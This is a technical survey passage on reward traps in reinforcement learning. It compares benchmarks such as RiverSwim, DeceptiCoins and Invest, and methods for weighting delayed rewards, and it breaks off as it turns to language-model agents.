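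*RiverSwim* is an exploration test that replaces the slips with a current. Osband and colleagues credit it to Strehl and Littman's *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (2008). The agent moves along a row of six states. Swimming left always works and gives a reward of 5 at the left end. Swimming right gives a reward of 10,000 at the right end, but it often leaves the agent where it was.

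At γ = 0.99, a reward of 5 at every step forever has a discounted value of 500. A single reward of 10,000 has a higher discounted value if it arrives within 298 steps. An agent that always swims right typically needs only a few dozen, so staying on the left is a learning failure. Random exploration does badly because the agent needs many moves to the right, and each greedy move to the left undoes one.

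*SixArms*, from the same line of work, starts the agent in a room with six levers. Each lever has some probability of opening a different room, where the agent can collect a reward repeatedly. The levers that work least often lead to the rooms with the largest rewards. Discounting matters somewhat more here. At γ = 0.99, a room whose lever works once in a hundred pulls loses about half its value to the delay, so its reward must be about twice as large to be worth as much as a room that opens at once.

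A similar choice between arms can trap agents that are meant to learn how to explore. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, a single policy trains on many related tasks and is scored over a whole sequence of episodes in each. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes a case in which the first arm gives more reward than the average arm but less than the best one. Early in training, the agent can't yet make use of a good arm when it finds one, so exploring lowers its reward on average. The agent therefore learns to stop exploring and pull only the first arm. According to the paper, three leading methods, RL², VariBAD and HyperX, fail in this way, and the failure can occur even when ordinary reinforcement learning would solve each task easily.

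This can be explained without discounting, because exploring, like going right in the two-branch example, has a low on-policy value until the agent learns what to do afterwards.

### Tests for a single cause

*Behaviour Suite*, the collection by Osband and colleagues that includes Deep Sea, also has a test aimed at the discount factor. In the *discounting chain*, the agent chooses between rewards that arrive after different delays. Suppose it can have 1 at step 1 or 1.1 at step 100. The later reward is optimal when

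1.1γ⁹⁹ > 1, or γ > 0.99904

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the later reward has a discounted value of only 0.41, so the setting itself guarantees that the agent fails. At this discount factor, a reward that is 10% larger justifies waiting at most nine extra steps.

On such a test, an agent that maximises its discounted objective perfectly can score worse than one that chooses between the two rewards at random. The first agent takes the 1 every time and loses 0.1 per episode, while the random agent loses only 0.05 on average.

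The *umbrella* test isolates a different difficulty, that of connecting a result with the decision that caused it. The agent makes one decision that matters, at the start, and finds out at the end of the episode whether it was right. In between, it sees irrelevant information. Osband and colleagues vary the length of the episode and the number of irrelevant features separately, each from 1 to 100. There is no early reward to settle for, and both possible results arrive at the same time, so discounting shrinks them equally and can't change which decision is best.

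The suite groups the discounting chain and the umbrella tests under credit assignment, although an agent can fail the discounting chain because of its objective and the umbrella tests only because of how it learns. DQN did quite well in this group and extremely poorly on exploration, where 5% of its actions were random. Bootstrapped DQN did far better on exploration but scored almost the same as DQN on everything else. A designer who saw only a combined score would miss this difference.

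*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) generates small random environments, typically with eight states and eight actions, and can delay every reward by a chosen number of steps. Rajan and colleagues compare this delay to *Space Invaders*, where the points for hitting a ship arrive well after the shot, and nothing the player does in between affects them.

A reward trap requires unequal delays, with the smaller reward arriving first. Delaying every reward by d steps makes learning harder, but in an endless task it multiplies the value of every policy by γᵈ and leaves their ranking unchanged.

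Such tests also take little computing time. Rajan and colleagues trained DQN for 20,000 steps in about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop, so 50 runs covering five delays took about half an hour. In contrast, one DQN run on an Atari game took them four days of processor time.

### Deceptive games

In *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues tested A2C, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on *DeceptiCoins* and three other games designed to mislead players. They used OpenAI's implementation, whose default γ is 0.99, and trained five agents per game or level for five million frames. Most stopped improving within two million.

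Six planning programs serve as a comparison. They don't train, but they can simulate the consequences of their moves, and they have 40 milliseconds to choose each move. The table gives average scores over about 150 plays.

| Program | DeceptiCoins 1 | DeceptiCoins 2 | DeceptiCoins 3 | Invest | Flower | WaferThinMints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 5.0 | 3.79 | 2.0 | 69.6 | 228.9 | −6.2 |
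| aStar | 3.36 | 3.54 | 1.33 | 17.5 | 605.0 | 1.9 |
| greedySearch | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.23 | 1.0 | 6.8 | −5.2 |
| sampleMCTS | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.99 | 3.5 | 392.7 | 5.7 |
| NovelTS | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 298.5 | 8.8 |
| Return42 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 190.1 | 329.7 | −2.7 |
| YBCriber | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 10.9 | 300.7 | 5.2 |

No program did well on every game. YBCriber got the best score on all three levels of *DeceptiCoins* but was far behind on *Invest*. Bontrager and colleagues call comparing the planners with A2C "apples and oranges", since the planners can look ahead and A2C can train.

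DeceptiCoins has three levels, each larger than the last, and all of them offer a choice between a few nearby coins and a more rewarding path farther away. A2C learned the better path on the smallest level, took several times as long to learn it on the second, and settled for the nearby coins on the third. The agent starts next to the nearby coins, so random play nearly always leads there first.

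On the third level, A2C scored 2 and the best planner scored 4. At γ = 0.99, a reward twice as large is worth waiting up to 69 extra steps for, and Bontrager and colleagues describe all the levels as relatively small. The far path was therefore very probably optimal for A2C too, which makes its lower score a learning failure. In recordings, the agent seemed to be trying to collect every coin without having learned that the near path would shut it in.

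In **Flower**, seeds are worth nothing when they appear and grow into flowers worth up to 10 points. Once the agent has picked a flower and moved away, a new one starts growing. The best strategy is to wait until each flower is fully grown. A2C's score rose while it was learning where the flowers were, then dropped as it found a circuit through all of them and ran it faster and faster, leaving them less time to grow.

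Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the agent updates its expectations to match its new speed and forgets that slower harvests gave more reward. A low discount factor could also explain the decline, because faster harvests might raise the discounted return while lowering the score. The paper doesn't report how fast the flowers grow, so how low the discount factor would have to be is unknown. Some planners scored high, but the researchers think those programs were probably just worse at reaching the flowers, so their scores aren't good evidence of patience.

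In **Invest**, the agent collects a few coins and can then give points to three bankers, who return a larger sum after a delay. Each investment begins with a loss, so keeping the points is tempting.

| Banker | Points in | Points out | Delay in steps | Profit | Profit at γ = 0.99 | Worthwhile above γ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.983 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8 | 1.21 | 0.987 |
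| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 | −0.95 | 0.992 |

The untrained agents bumped into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. Then they learned to avoid the immediate losses, giving up on Blue first, then Red, then Green, and their scores fell. Later they rediscovered Green and invested with it repeatedly, but none went back to Blue or Red.

At γ = 0.99, giving up on Blue was the right decision under the discounted objective, so this part of the shortfall is a failure of the objective. Giving up on Red was a learning failure, since Red offers the highest discounted profit. The agents abandoned the bankers in order of delay rather than discounted profit, which suggests they had trouble connecting a payment with the investment that produced it. A2C's updates used five real rewards followed by an estimate, so even Green's payment had to pass back through about six rounds of bootstrapping.

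The way the agents rediscovered Green supports this reading. After investing, each agent ran to a far corner and waited there until the banker returned. The walk took about as long as the delay, so the agent could use its position on the screen to track the time. Bontrager and colleagues compare this behavior to the "superstitions" that the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported in 1948 in pigeons that received food at regular intervals whatever they did. They suggest that A2C might have learned to use the slower bankers on a larger board, where a longer walk could match a longer delay.

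In **WaferThinMints**, the first nine mints are worth 1 point each, but a player who eats a tenth dies and loses 20 points. A waiter keeps putting down more mints and can trap a player who is already full. Eating late in the game is safer, but A2C rushed to the first mints and tried to avoid the rest. It averaged −6.2 points, the same as an agent that eats nine mints in every game and then dies in 76% of them. A2C was still improving when training ended, so we can't tell from this result where it would have settled.

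This environment is deceptive mainly because the reward for eating a mint changes from positive to negative at the tenth mint. After nine positive rewards, an agent is likely to predict another one unless it has learned to use the small bar that shows how full it is.

### Rewards that distract without competing

In *key-to-door* tasks, the agent can pick up a key, then spends time in a room full of apples, and finally reaches a door that opens only with the key. Each apple gives a small reward, the door gives a larger one, and the key gives none. The agent can collect both the apple and door rewards, so the apples aren't a trap in the strict sense. If each stage has a fixed length, picking up the key forgoes no reward and is optimal at every γ above 0.

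The apples in key-to-door make the task harder by adding noise to the returns. Suppose the apple reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 5 and the door is worth 1. An agent that judged the key by comparing total returns would need about 200 episodes with the key and 200 without it before the difference reached two standard errors. If the apple reward didn't vary, one episode with the key and one without it would be enough. Key-to-door is therefore closer to the umbrella test than to *DeceptiCoins*, though an agent that had learned only about apples might also stop passing near the key.

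A reward can distract an agent more directly if collecting it takes time the agent needs for the main task. Malegaonkar and colleagues' invisible-path task has this structure, and modern networks without an exploration bonus still failed at it in 2026.

### Atari games

The three Atari games that researchers often cite as examples of short-sighted behaviour pose different problems. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb, jump and avoid a skull before reaching the first reward. Bontrager and colleagues compare it to the large levels of *DeceptiCoins*, since random exploration didn't get close to the goal. But *Montezuma's Revenge* has no smaller reward nearby to settle for, so the difficulty is exploration, which Go-Explore overcame in 2019.

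*Private Eye* is also mainly an exploration problem. The player is a detective who looks for clues and stolen goods in a large town, and an agent can search for a long time without finding anything worth many points.

*Skiing* depends much more on the discount factor. The score is the time taken, plus five seconds added at the end for every gate missed. Going straight down is quick but misses most gates. If γ = 0.99 and a run lasts 30 seconds with 15 decisions a second, a penalty at the bottom is discounted at the top to 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1%, of its full value. The penalty for missing a gate near the start is then equivalent to about 0.05 seconds, so the time lost on almost any detour to pass through it outweighs the penalty. Ignoring the early gates is therefore a failure of the objective. The penalty still matters for the last few gates because they are close to the end of the run.

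In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including these three. It trained a family of policies with different discount factors and different amounts of exploration, and learned during training which to use. Its success doesn't show whether varying the discount factor or varying the exploration mattered in a given game.

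### Comparing the tests

Deep Sea, FrozenLake with two goals and Hallway mainly test exploration. The next table covers the other environments.

| Environment | Is the larger or later reward optimal at γ = 0.99? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strens chain | Yes, above 0.836 | Exploration and slow value updates |
| Loop | Yes, at every γ above 0 | Exploration |
| Aslanides's chain | Yes, above about 0.67 | Length of planning |
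| RiverSwim | Yes | Exploration |
| SixArms | Depends on the rooms' rewards | Exploration |
| Discounting chain, 1 or 1.1 at step 100 | No, only above 0.99904 | Discount factor |
| Umbrella | Yes, at every γ above 0 | Credit over a delay |
| DeceptiCoins, level 3 | Very probably | Exploration |
| Flower | Unknown | Discount factor or learning |
| Invest, Red banker | Yes, above 0.987 | Credit over a delay |
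| Invest, Blue banker | No, only above 0.992 | Discount factor |
| Key-to-door | Yes, if stages have fixed lengths | Noisy credit over a delay |
| Skiing, early gates | No | Discount factor |

A designer can use these tests to narrow down a problem in a larger task. Osband and colleagues give the example of a researcher who improves an agent's exploration and sees no gain on a hard task. Either the exploration isn't better or it wasn't the bottleneck. Running the agent on small exploration tests can show within hours whether its exploration improved, but not whether exploration was the bottleneck, because a large task may combine a low γ, noisy returns and poor exploration, and fixing one may change nothing while the others remain.

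Some lessons carry over to larger tasks. Rajan and colleagues found that one action duration clearly worked best in their simple movement task. When they tuned the same setting in more complex simulated robots, performance in some cases doubled compared with the default. The effect was much smaller in the easier robot tasks, so the result from the simple task predicted that the setting could matter but not how much.

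Size can also change the result for a single agent, as A2C's results on three levels of *DeceptiCoins* show. RiverSwim and the Strens chain each come in only one size, and an agent that solves a task with six states may fail when there are sixty. Osband and colleagues therefore vary the size of most of their tests and measure how quickly learning slows as the tests grow. Extending that trend to a task with millions of states is still a guess, particularly for agents that use neural networks.

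Tests built around a trap can't show how common traps are in other tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks are better evidence because most came from existing games. In a third of them, an agent that chose actions by their value under random play went wrong. But the tasks were all deterministic and small enough for exact calculation, and many tasks now used to train agents are neither.

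## Training methods that give later rewards more weight

In *Invest*, A2C gave up on the Blue banker because its discounted objective favoured doing so, but it gave up on the Red banker because it failed to learn the behaviour that the same objective favoured. Changing how much delayed rewards count can fix an objective failure, as with Blue, whereas making them easier to learn about without changing the objective can fix only a learning failure, as with Red. Papers rarely state which kind of fix they offer, but it is usually clear from their formulas.

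### Hyperbolic discounting

With a fixed discount factor, every extra step of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. Experiments with people and animals suggest a different pattern, *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward t steps away has the weight

1 / (1 + kt)

for some positive k. With k = 0.01, the first step of delay costs about 1%, just as it does at γ = 0.99, but later steps cost much less.

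| Delay in steps | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Hyperbolic weight, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.091 |

A reward 1,000 steps away must therefore be 11 times as large as an immediate one, instead of about 23,000 times. A reward ten times as large is worth waiting for up to 900 steps, instead of 229. Hyperbolic discounting makes objective failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. In the two-branch example, going left is still optimal when k is above 1.

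Q-learning can't use these weights directly, because its update relies on every step of delay having the same effect. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, got round this with an identity:

∫₀¹ (γᵏ)ᵗ dγ = 1 / (1 + kt)

The hyperbolic discount curve is a weighted average of exponential ones, so an agent can learn separate action values for a range of discount factors, each by ordinary Q-learning, and take their weighted sum. Averaging also makes sense if γ is the chance of surviving each step, because an agent that doesn't know how dangerous its environment is should average over the possible values of γ.

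In practice, the agent learns values for only a few discount factors, and the largest one limits how much weight a late reward can get. If it is 0.99 and the weights add up to 1, a reward 1,000 steps away gets a weight of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, the 0.00004 in the table. To give such distant rewards more weight, the agent still has to learn values at a γ closer to 1, which makes the estimates noisier.

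An agent that discounts hyperbolically can also reverse its preference as a reward gets closer. Suppose k = 1, and a fork offers a reward of 1 immediately or 3 after five more steps. Ten steps before the fork, the small reward is worth 1/11 ≈ 0.09 and the large one 3/16 ≈ 0.19. At the fork, they are worth 1 and 0.5. The agent therefore sets out for the large reward but takes the small one at the fork. An exponential discounter would rank the two rewards the same way at both points, so hyperbolic discounting creates this trap.

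The best-supported benefit comes from training an agent to predict value over several horizons at once. Fedus and colleagues found that this often improved Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, on Atari games, even without hyperbolic discounting. The extra predictions seem to help the network learn useful features, which would address learning failure.

Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2022), in *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gave PPO five value outputs with different discount factors and combined them to approximate hyperbolic discounting. They trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested on unseen levels. Scores improved by up to 200% over ordinary PPO, and the modified agents did well on more than half of the tasks. They ran no control that had five outputs but used a single discount factor to choose actions, so the gain could come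 from the extra outputs or from the hyperbolic discounting.

### Short horizons as a source of features

Che and colleagues deliberately keep the objective fixed. They train four networks on the same experience, with effective horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each shorter-horizon network passes its internal features to the network with the next longer horizon, but only the 100-step network chooses actions. Errors in the 100-step network can't alter the shorter-horizon networks, which learn from their own, steadier targets.

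On 57 Atari games, the average final score rose from 0.93 to 1.06, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. A single network as large as the four combined scored about 0.94. A shared network of that size that predicted all four horizons scored 1.03. Most of the gain therefore came from using several horizons, and some from keeping the networks separate.

In simulated robot tasks, the method finished ahead in 465 of 720 matched pairs, although it was behind on average during the first half of training. Since the final network still uses γ = 0.99, the method can't help where the small reward is optimal at that γ. It could plausibly help where the larger reward is optimal but the agent fails to learn to pursue it, but this is untested.

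### A mixture that learns its own weights

Samiei and colleagues let the agent decide how much each horizon should count. It keeps a table of action values for each discount factor and combines them as

Q_mix(s, a) = Σ wᵢ(s) Qᵢ(s, a)

where the weights add up to 1 and can differ between states. A small network sets the weights and learns by reducing the squared error in an undiscounted update, r + Q_mix(s′, a′) − Q_mix(s, a), averaged over the next action.

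The agent spent 4,000 episodes on each of three gridworld tasks in sequence. The first was to collect 40 scattered items, the second was to reach a goal past lava, and the third was a four-room task with a disappearing jackpot. In the third task, the jackpot was worth 36 points and eight small rewards were worth 4 points in total. Across ten seeds, returns stayed between 36 and 40 out of 40, about as high as those from the best single discount factor for each task.

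The agent learned to collect the jackpot in every seed, but it collected the last 4 points less consistently. The weights did not reliably favour discount factors that work well alone. In the four-room task, they favoured such factors in four seeds and factors that don't work well alone in five, which leaves one seed unaccounted for. Some agents collected the jackpot even though a single-horizon agent with their favoured discount factor failed to.

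An agent that mixes values from several discount factors can avoid an objective failure even when most of the weight is on a factor that would cause one. In the trap-jackpot fork, suppose the agent mixes values at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. Going left is worth 10 at both, while going right is worth 0.32 at γ = 0.2 and 131.2 at γ = 0.9. Going right has the higher mixed value once the weight on γ = 0.9 exceeds about 7%.

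The training signal may also explain the odd weights. On a step with no reward, an accurate estimate at discount factor γ has an undiscounted error of (1−γ) times the value of the next state. If the jackpot is 19 steps beyond that state, the error is about 0.25 at γ = 0.992 but only 0.00003 at γ = 0.5, because the short-horizon estimate of the next state's value is close to zero. Samiei and colleagues prove that their method finds the best discount factor, but the proof assumes that this discount factor also has the smallest error.

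### Subtracting the average reward

In a task without episodes, an agent can learn from rewards measured against their average, r̄. The update error is then

δ = r − r̄ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the agent adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α and η are step sizes. With γ = 1, this is an *average-reward method*. With γ below 1, it is reward centring, and the choice matters a great deal in a trap.

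In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 40 at the end of every 20 steps, the options are worth 10 and 6.2 at γ = 0.9. Centring the rewards on an average of 1 lowers both values by 10, to 0 and −3.8, so the agent still prefers the small reward. An agent that maximises average reward prefers the longer cycle, which averages 2 per step. Average-reward methods therefore fix objective failure when rewards repeat, but they still ignore one-off rewards.

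Reward centring helps learning and makes a higher γ easier to use. In Naik and colleagues' three-state loop, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 inflated every value without centring, but with it the best state's value changed only from 1.07 to 1.01. In a queueing task, Q-learning with centring did not get worse even at discount factors very close to 1.

A simple running average of rewards works if the agent is learning about its own current behaviour. In one test, Naik and colleagues estimated values for a policy with an average reward of 0.25, using data from another policy that went right more often. The running average settled near 0.5. At γ = 0.99, that error of about 0.25 shifts every value by about 25, the kind of offset centring should remove. Updating r̄ from δ, as above, largely avoids the error.

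*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that this version improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm it tested. It reports an average 10.76% gain in reward per step on simulated-robot tasks.

Centring can backfire in episodic tasks. In the two-branch example, an agent that always goes left averages 1 per step, so centring subtracts 1 from every reward. Left is then worth 0, and at γ = 0.99 right is worth 9.14 − 9.56 ≈ −0.43. Centring therefore makes left optimal at a discount factor where right was clearly better.

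### Putting values on a logarithmic scale

van Seijen and colleagues questioned the usual explanation for poor results at low discount factors, that the differences between action values become too small. Their experiments pointed instead to how much these differences vary from state to state.

Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 10 and γ = 0.9. When the reward is one step away, a two-step detour lowers the value by 1.71. When it is 50 steps away, the same detour lowers the value by only 0.01. A network that has to fit both cases will tend to miss the small difference. But the detour lowers the logarithm of the value by −2 ln 0.9 = 0.21 at any distance.

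Their method therefore stores

f(Q) = a ln(Q + γᵏ) + b

where a and b set the scale and the small constant γᵏ keeps the logarithm finite when Q is zero. Van Seijen and colleagues proved that the method converges under standard assumptions and showed that it makes lower discount factors usable with neural networks.

A logarithm preserves the order of values, so this method doesn't change which action is best. At γ = 0.5, going left in the two-branch example has a log value of 0 and going right about −3.9, so the agent still goes left. The method helps only when the optimal policy at a low γ is the right one but a network can't learn it.

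### Raising γ during training

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team game *Dota 2* in 2019, made about 7.5 decisions a second. During training, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. This lengthened the delay that halves a reward's weight from 46 seconds to about five minutes. It also became worth waiting up to about 17 minutes, rather than about 2.5, for a reward ten times as large as an early one.

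OpenAI later resumed training from an agent with a three-minute horizon and tried longer horizons. Agents trained with longer horizons won more games against the starting agent, with diminishing returns. This supports using a long horizon for a skilled agent, but doesn't test whether raising γ gradually works better than starting with a high γ.

The schedule can remove an objective failure once γ passes the threshold, but by then the agent may have spent a long time learning to take the small reward. If a policy-gradient agent has learned at γ = 0.5 to go left almost every time, raising γ to 0.99 only turns its objective failure into a learning failure, because the agent still rarely tries right.

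### Shaping rewards without changing the optimum

*Reward shaping* adds extra rewards along the way, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the real one. Ng, Harada and Russell gave the standard safe form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s) for every state, and each step from s to s′ earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged takes one line. Over T steps starting from s₀, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

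[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. (In an endless task with bounded potentials, the first term vanishes as T grows.) No action can affect −Φ(s₀). Every policy's value from a given state therefore moves by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

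In the two-branch example with γ = 0.95, let Φ be the best achievable value of each state, which is 6.30 at the start and rises to 10 just before the last step. Each step to the right then earns a shaped reward of exactly 0. Going left earns 1 − 6.30 = −5.30, and leaving the right branch early earns −6.6 or less. Because each mistake is punished immediately, the agent no longer has to carry a value back over ten steps.

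The designer had to know the optimal policy to choose these potentials. Worse potentials can slow learning or draw the agent towards the small reward during training, although they don't change which policy is optimal.

The same proof shows that potential-based shaping can't fix an objective failure when the agent and the shaping formula use the same γ, but it can when their values differ. If the formula uses 0.95 and the agent uses 0.5, the rewards above still make going right worth 0 and going left worth −5.30, so the agent goes right. This depends on accurate potentials, because the guarantee no longer applies.

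### How a helpful bonus becomes a trap

An agent in a corridor gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal ten steps away, which ends the episode. If a designer adds 0.5 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away, the agent can step forwards and back forever, collecting 0.5 every two steps.

| γ | Walking straight to the goal | Stepping back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
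| 0.99 | 13.9 | 25.1 |

At γ = 0.99, the best policy never reaches the goal, so raising the discount factor, which fixes many traps, creates one here. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this by penalizing the step back. The discounted shaping rewards for a round trip from s sum to −(1−γ²)Φ(s), which is never positive if the potentials aren't negative.

Even potential-based shaping can make an agent prefer the wrong branch if the end of an episode has a nonzero potential. In the two-branch example with γ = 0.95, giving the end of the left branch a potential of 6 would add 5.7 to the return for going left, and no later step would cancel it. Going left would then return 6.7, compared with 6.3 for going right.

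### Redistributing the return

RUDDER, a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, learns how to redistribute an episode's reward across its steps. A recurrent network processes each episode and predicts its total return after every step. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction, with a correction at the end so that the rewards add up to the actual return.

If RUDDER redistributes reward perfectly for the current policy, the expected future reward after any action is zero. The agent can then compare actions by their immediate rewards alone, whatever its discount factor, so RUDDER can address objective failure as well as learning failure.

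The redistributed reward for a step still depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. Suppose the agent in the two-branch example chooses at random everywhere. The predicted return is 0.51 at the start, 1 after going left and 0.02 after going right, so the first step right earns −0.49. If the agent reliably finishes the right branch but still picks at random at the fork, the predicted return at the start is 5.5 and the same step earns +4.5. Redistribution removes the delay, but the agent has to learn the later decisions before the first step right earns a positive reward.

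Two of Arjona-Medina and colleagues' test tasks are reward traps. In one, the agent gets small rewards for moving away from a bomb and small penalties for approaching it, but reaching the bomb gives a 50% chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end. In the other, two particular opening moves bring an immediate penalty of 50 and a reward of 150 on the twentieth move, while any other opening brings an immediate reward of 50. All runs used γ = 1, meaning later rewards were not discounted, so an agent that kept taking the small reward would have failed to learn the better policy.

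The researchers counted the episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best expected return, over 100 trials. RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than every other method at every delay, and its lead grew roughly exponentially with the delay. In the task with the opening moves, the other methods included potential-based shaping and two variants. Their potentials came from RUDDER's redistribution, so the comparison didn't test shaping with a well-chosen potential.

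The advantage was smaller on Atari. RUDDER learned faster than a PPO baseline on 32 of 52 games and finished with a higher score on 29. It improved scores considerably on four games chosen for their delayed rewards. The researchers warn that the recurrent network takes extra time to train, performs poorly on very long sequences and can assign rewards to irrelevant events.

### Learning a new reward

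Tessler and Mannor use a learned substitute reward to undo discounting. In principle, dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ would cancel the discount, but at γ = 0.97 this would multiply a reward at step 1,000 by about 17 trillion. They instead learn the substitute reward by comparing pairs of past stretches of experience.

In one example, a puddle lies on the way to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, or −0.5 in the puddle. When the discount factor γ is below about 0.7, the optimal policy stays in the puddle for a total reward of −11, although walking to the goal would give −6.5. The objective causes this failure, and a suitable substitute reward removes it. On the hopping robot, the method also raised the average score by about 6% at γ = 0.99, the best setting for the ordinary agent. The method needs no extra experience but much more computation.

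In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) addressed learning failure with a method called ExploRS, which adds a learned reward and an exploration bonus to the real reward. The learned reward is adjusted to help the policy earn more real reward, and the bonus is given for reaching rarely visited states. The test environments included a four-room gridworld and a chain, both with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0.01 at a distractor.

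In the chain, the goal is 20 steps to the right of the start and the distractor is on the left. Episodes last 40 steps and γ is 0.99. Collecting 0.01 at every step would be worth at most 0.33, while reaching the goal is worth about 0.8, so settling for the distractor is a learning failure.

ExploRS did better than all the other methods tested in both environments, over 20 runs each. In the chain with the distractor, three methods that learned a reward without an exploration bonus sometimes failed or ended with a worse policy. Two of these were Devidze's own adaptations of published methods, so the original methods may perform differently.

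A theorem helps explain why both the learned reward and the bonus matter. For a simplified learner on a chain of this size without the distractor, learning takes at least 524,288 steps on average with either no shaping or the learned reward alone. The learned reward can't help until the agent has found the goal. Learning takes 1,240 steps with the bonus alone and at most 62 with both.

### Making fewer decisions

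A *temporally extended action*, or option, commits the agent to one behaviour for several steps. If each choice in the two-branch example lasted five steps, a random agent would complete the right branch once in four episodes on average, and bootstrapping would carry the value back to the fork on the second completion.

Whether options change the objective depends on how they are discounted. Designers normally multiply the value of the state that follows a τ-step option by γ^τ, which leaves the weight of every reward unchanged and only makes learning easier. If the designer instead applies γ once per option, the larger reward is discounted for one decision rather than nine steps. At γ = 0.5, this raises its value from 0.02 to 5 and removes the objective failure.

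Options can also make the best behaviour impossible. Matthews and colleagues cite a result that splits an agent's regret into the regret from learning to choose among its options and the loss from having only those options. In their *NetHack* agent, a controller chooses a mix of five rewards, for things like eating food or going back up a level, and a duration of 1 to 128 steps. A second policy then pursues that mix for the chosen number of steps.

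The hierarchical agent learned more slowly than its rivals at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished ahead after 40 billion. Its controller's discount factor had little effect on the score, even though PPO was sensitive to γ in the same game. Adding more rewards to the mix generally helped the agent, whereas an earlier hierarchical method that followed one reward at a time got worse with more rewards. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the agent's advantage probably comes from better exploration rather than better long-term credit assignment, which would make hierarchy a remedy for learning failure here.

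Results from robot simulations support horizon reduction more strongly. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many existing methods plateaued far below the best possible performance, and shortening the horizon with n-step returns or hierarchical policies helped substantially. Because the data were fixed, better exploration can't explain the improvement.

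Splitting a task into nearby subgoals works only if the agent is good at reaching them. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, gave agents ideal subgoals at a fixed distance and varied how far away the goals were during training. Training on distant goals made agents that learned by imitation much worse at reaching nearby subgoals, and it had a smaller effect on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

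A distant goal reveals little about the next move. For example, three objects can be put in place in six orders, and the final arrangement doesn't show which one came first. Discounting also makes the difference in value between a good move and a bad one shrink exponentially with the distance to the goal. Zhou and colleagues improved results across 16 environments by first training a policy on nearby goals, then training the long-range policy to respond to its inputs in a similar way. In their diagnostic tests, a perfect planner supplied the subgoals, but an agent in a reward trap would first have to choose subgoals that lead to the larger, later reward.

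### Costs and missing comparisons

| Method | Can it cure objective failure? | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | Partly | Several value estimates, preferences that can reverse |
| Learned mixture of horizons | Possibly | One table per discount factor, unreliable weights |
| Short-horizon features | No | Four networks, about 12% more training time on Atari |
| Average-reward methods | Yes, for repeated rewards | Ignores one-off rewards |
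| Reward centring | Only by making a higher γ usable | One extra number to learn, risky with episodes |
| Logarithmic values | No | Changes to the update rule |
| Raising γ | Yes, above the threshold | Noisier returns |
| Potential-based shaping | Not with one shared γ | Needs good potentials |
| RUDDER | Yes, if predictions are accurate | A recurrent network to train |
| Tessler and Mannor's learned reward | Yes | Much more computation |
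| ExploRS | No | A learned reward and visit counts |
| Options | Only if γ applies per option | Restricts behaviour |

Reward centring is the easiest of these methods to try, but only in tasks without episodes. Potential-based shaping adds almost no computation, though finding a good potential may take more work than solving the task.

Few of the experiments compare remedies of different kinds. Matthews and colleagues tested hierarchy against a higher γ, but could not feasibly run other hierarchical methods for billions of steps. Samiei and colleagues did not compare their mixture with other ways of adapting the discount factor. Devidze did not compare against RUDDER, and RUDDER's tests predate ExploRS and the learned mixture.

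Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested their traps only at γ = 1, and Devidze tested only at γ = 0.99, so neither experiment shows what the methods do when the discount factor makes the small reward optimal under the original objective. Tessler and Mannor tested this case in the puddle world, but they compared their learned reward only with ordinary discounted training.

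## Early rewards and language-model agents

A language model that answers a question or operates software also takes actions in sequence. Depending on the method, an action is a token (a word or part of a word) or a whole turn, such as a message or a tool call. The reward is usually one number given at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes γ = 1 as typical for training with verifiable rewards, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models use it.

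With γ = 1 and a single final reward, discounting can't cause an objective failure, and the agent has no early reward to take instead. But training can still favour the short term in other ways, such as through the parameter λ.

### How λ fades the final reward

PPO adjusts each token's probability according to its *advantage*, an estimate of how much better things went after that token than expected:

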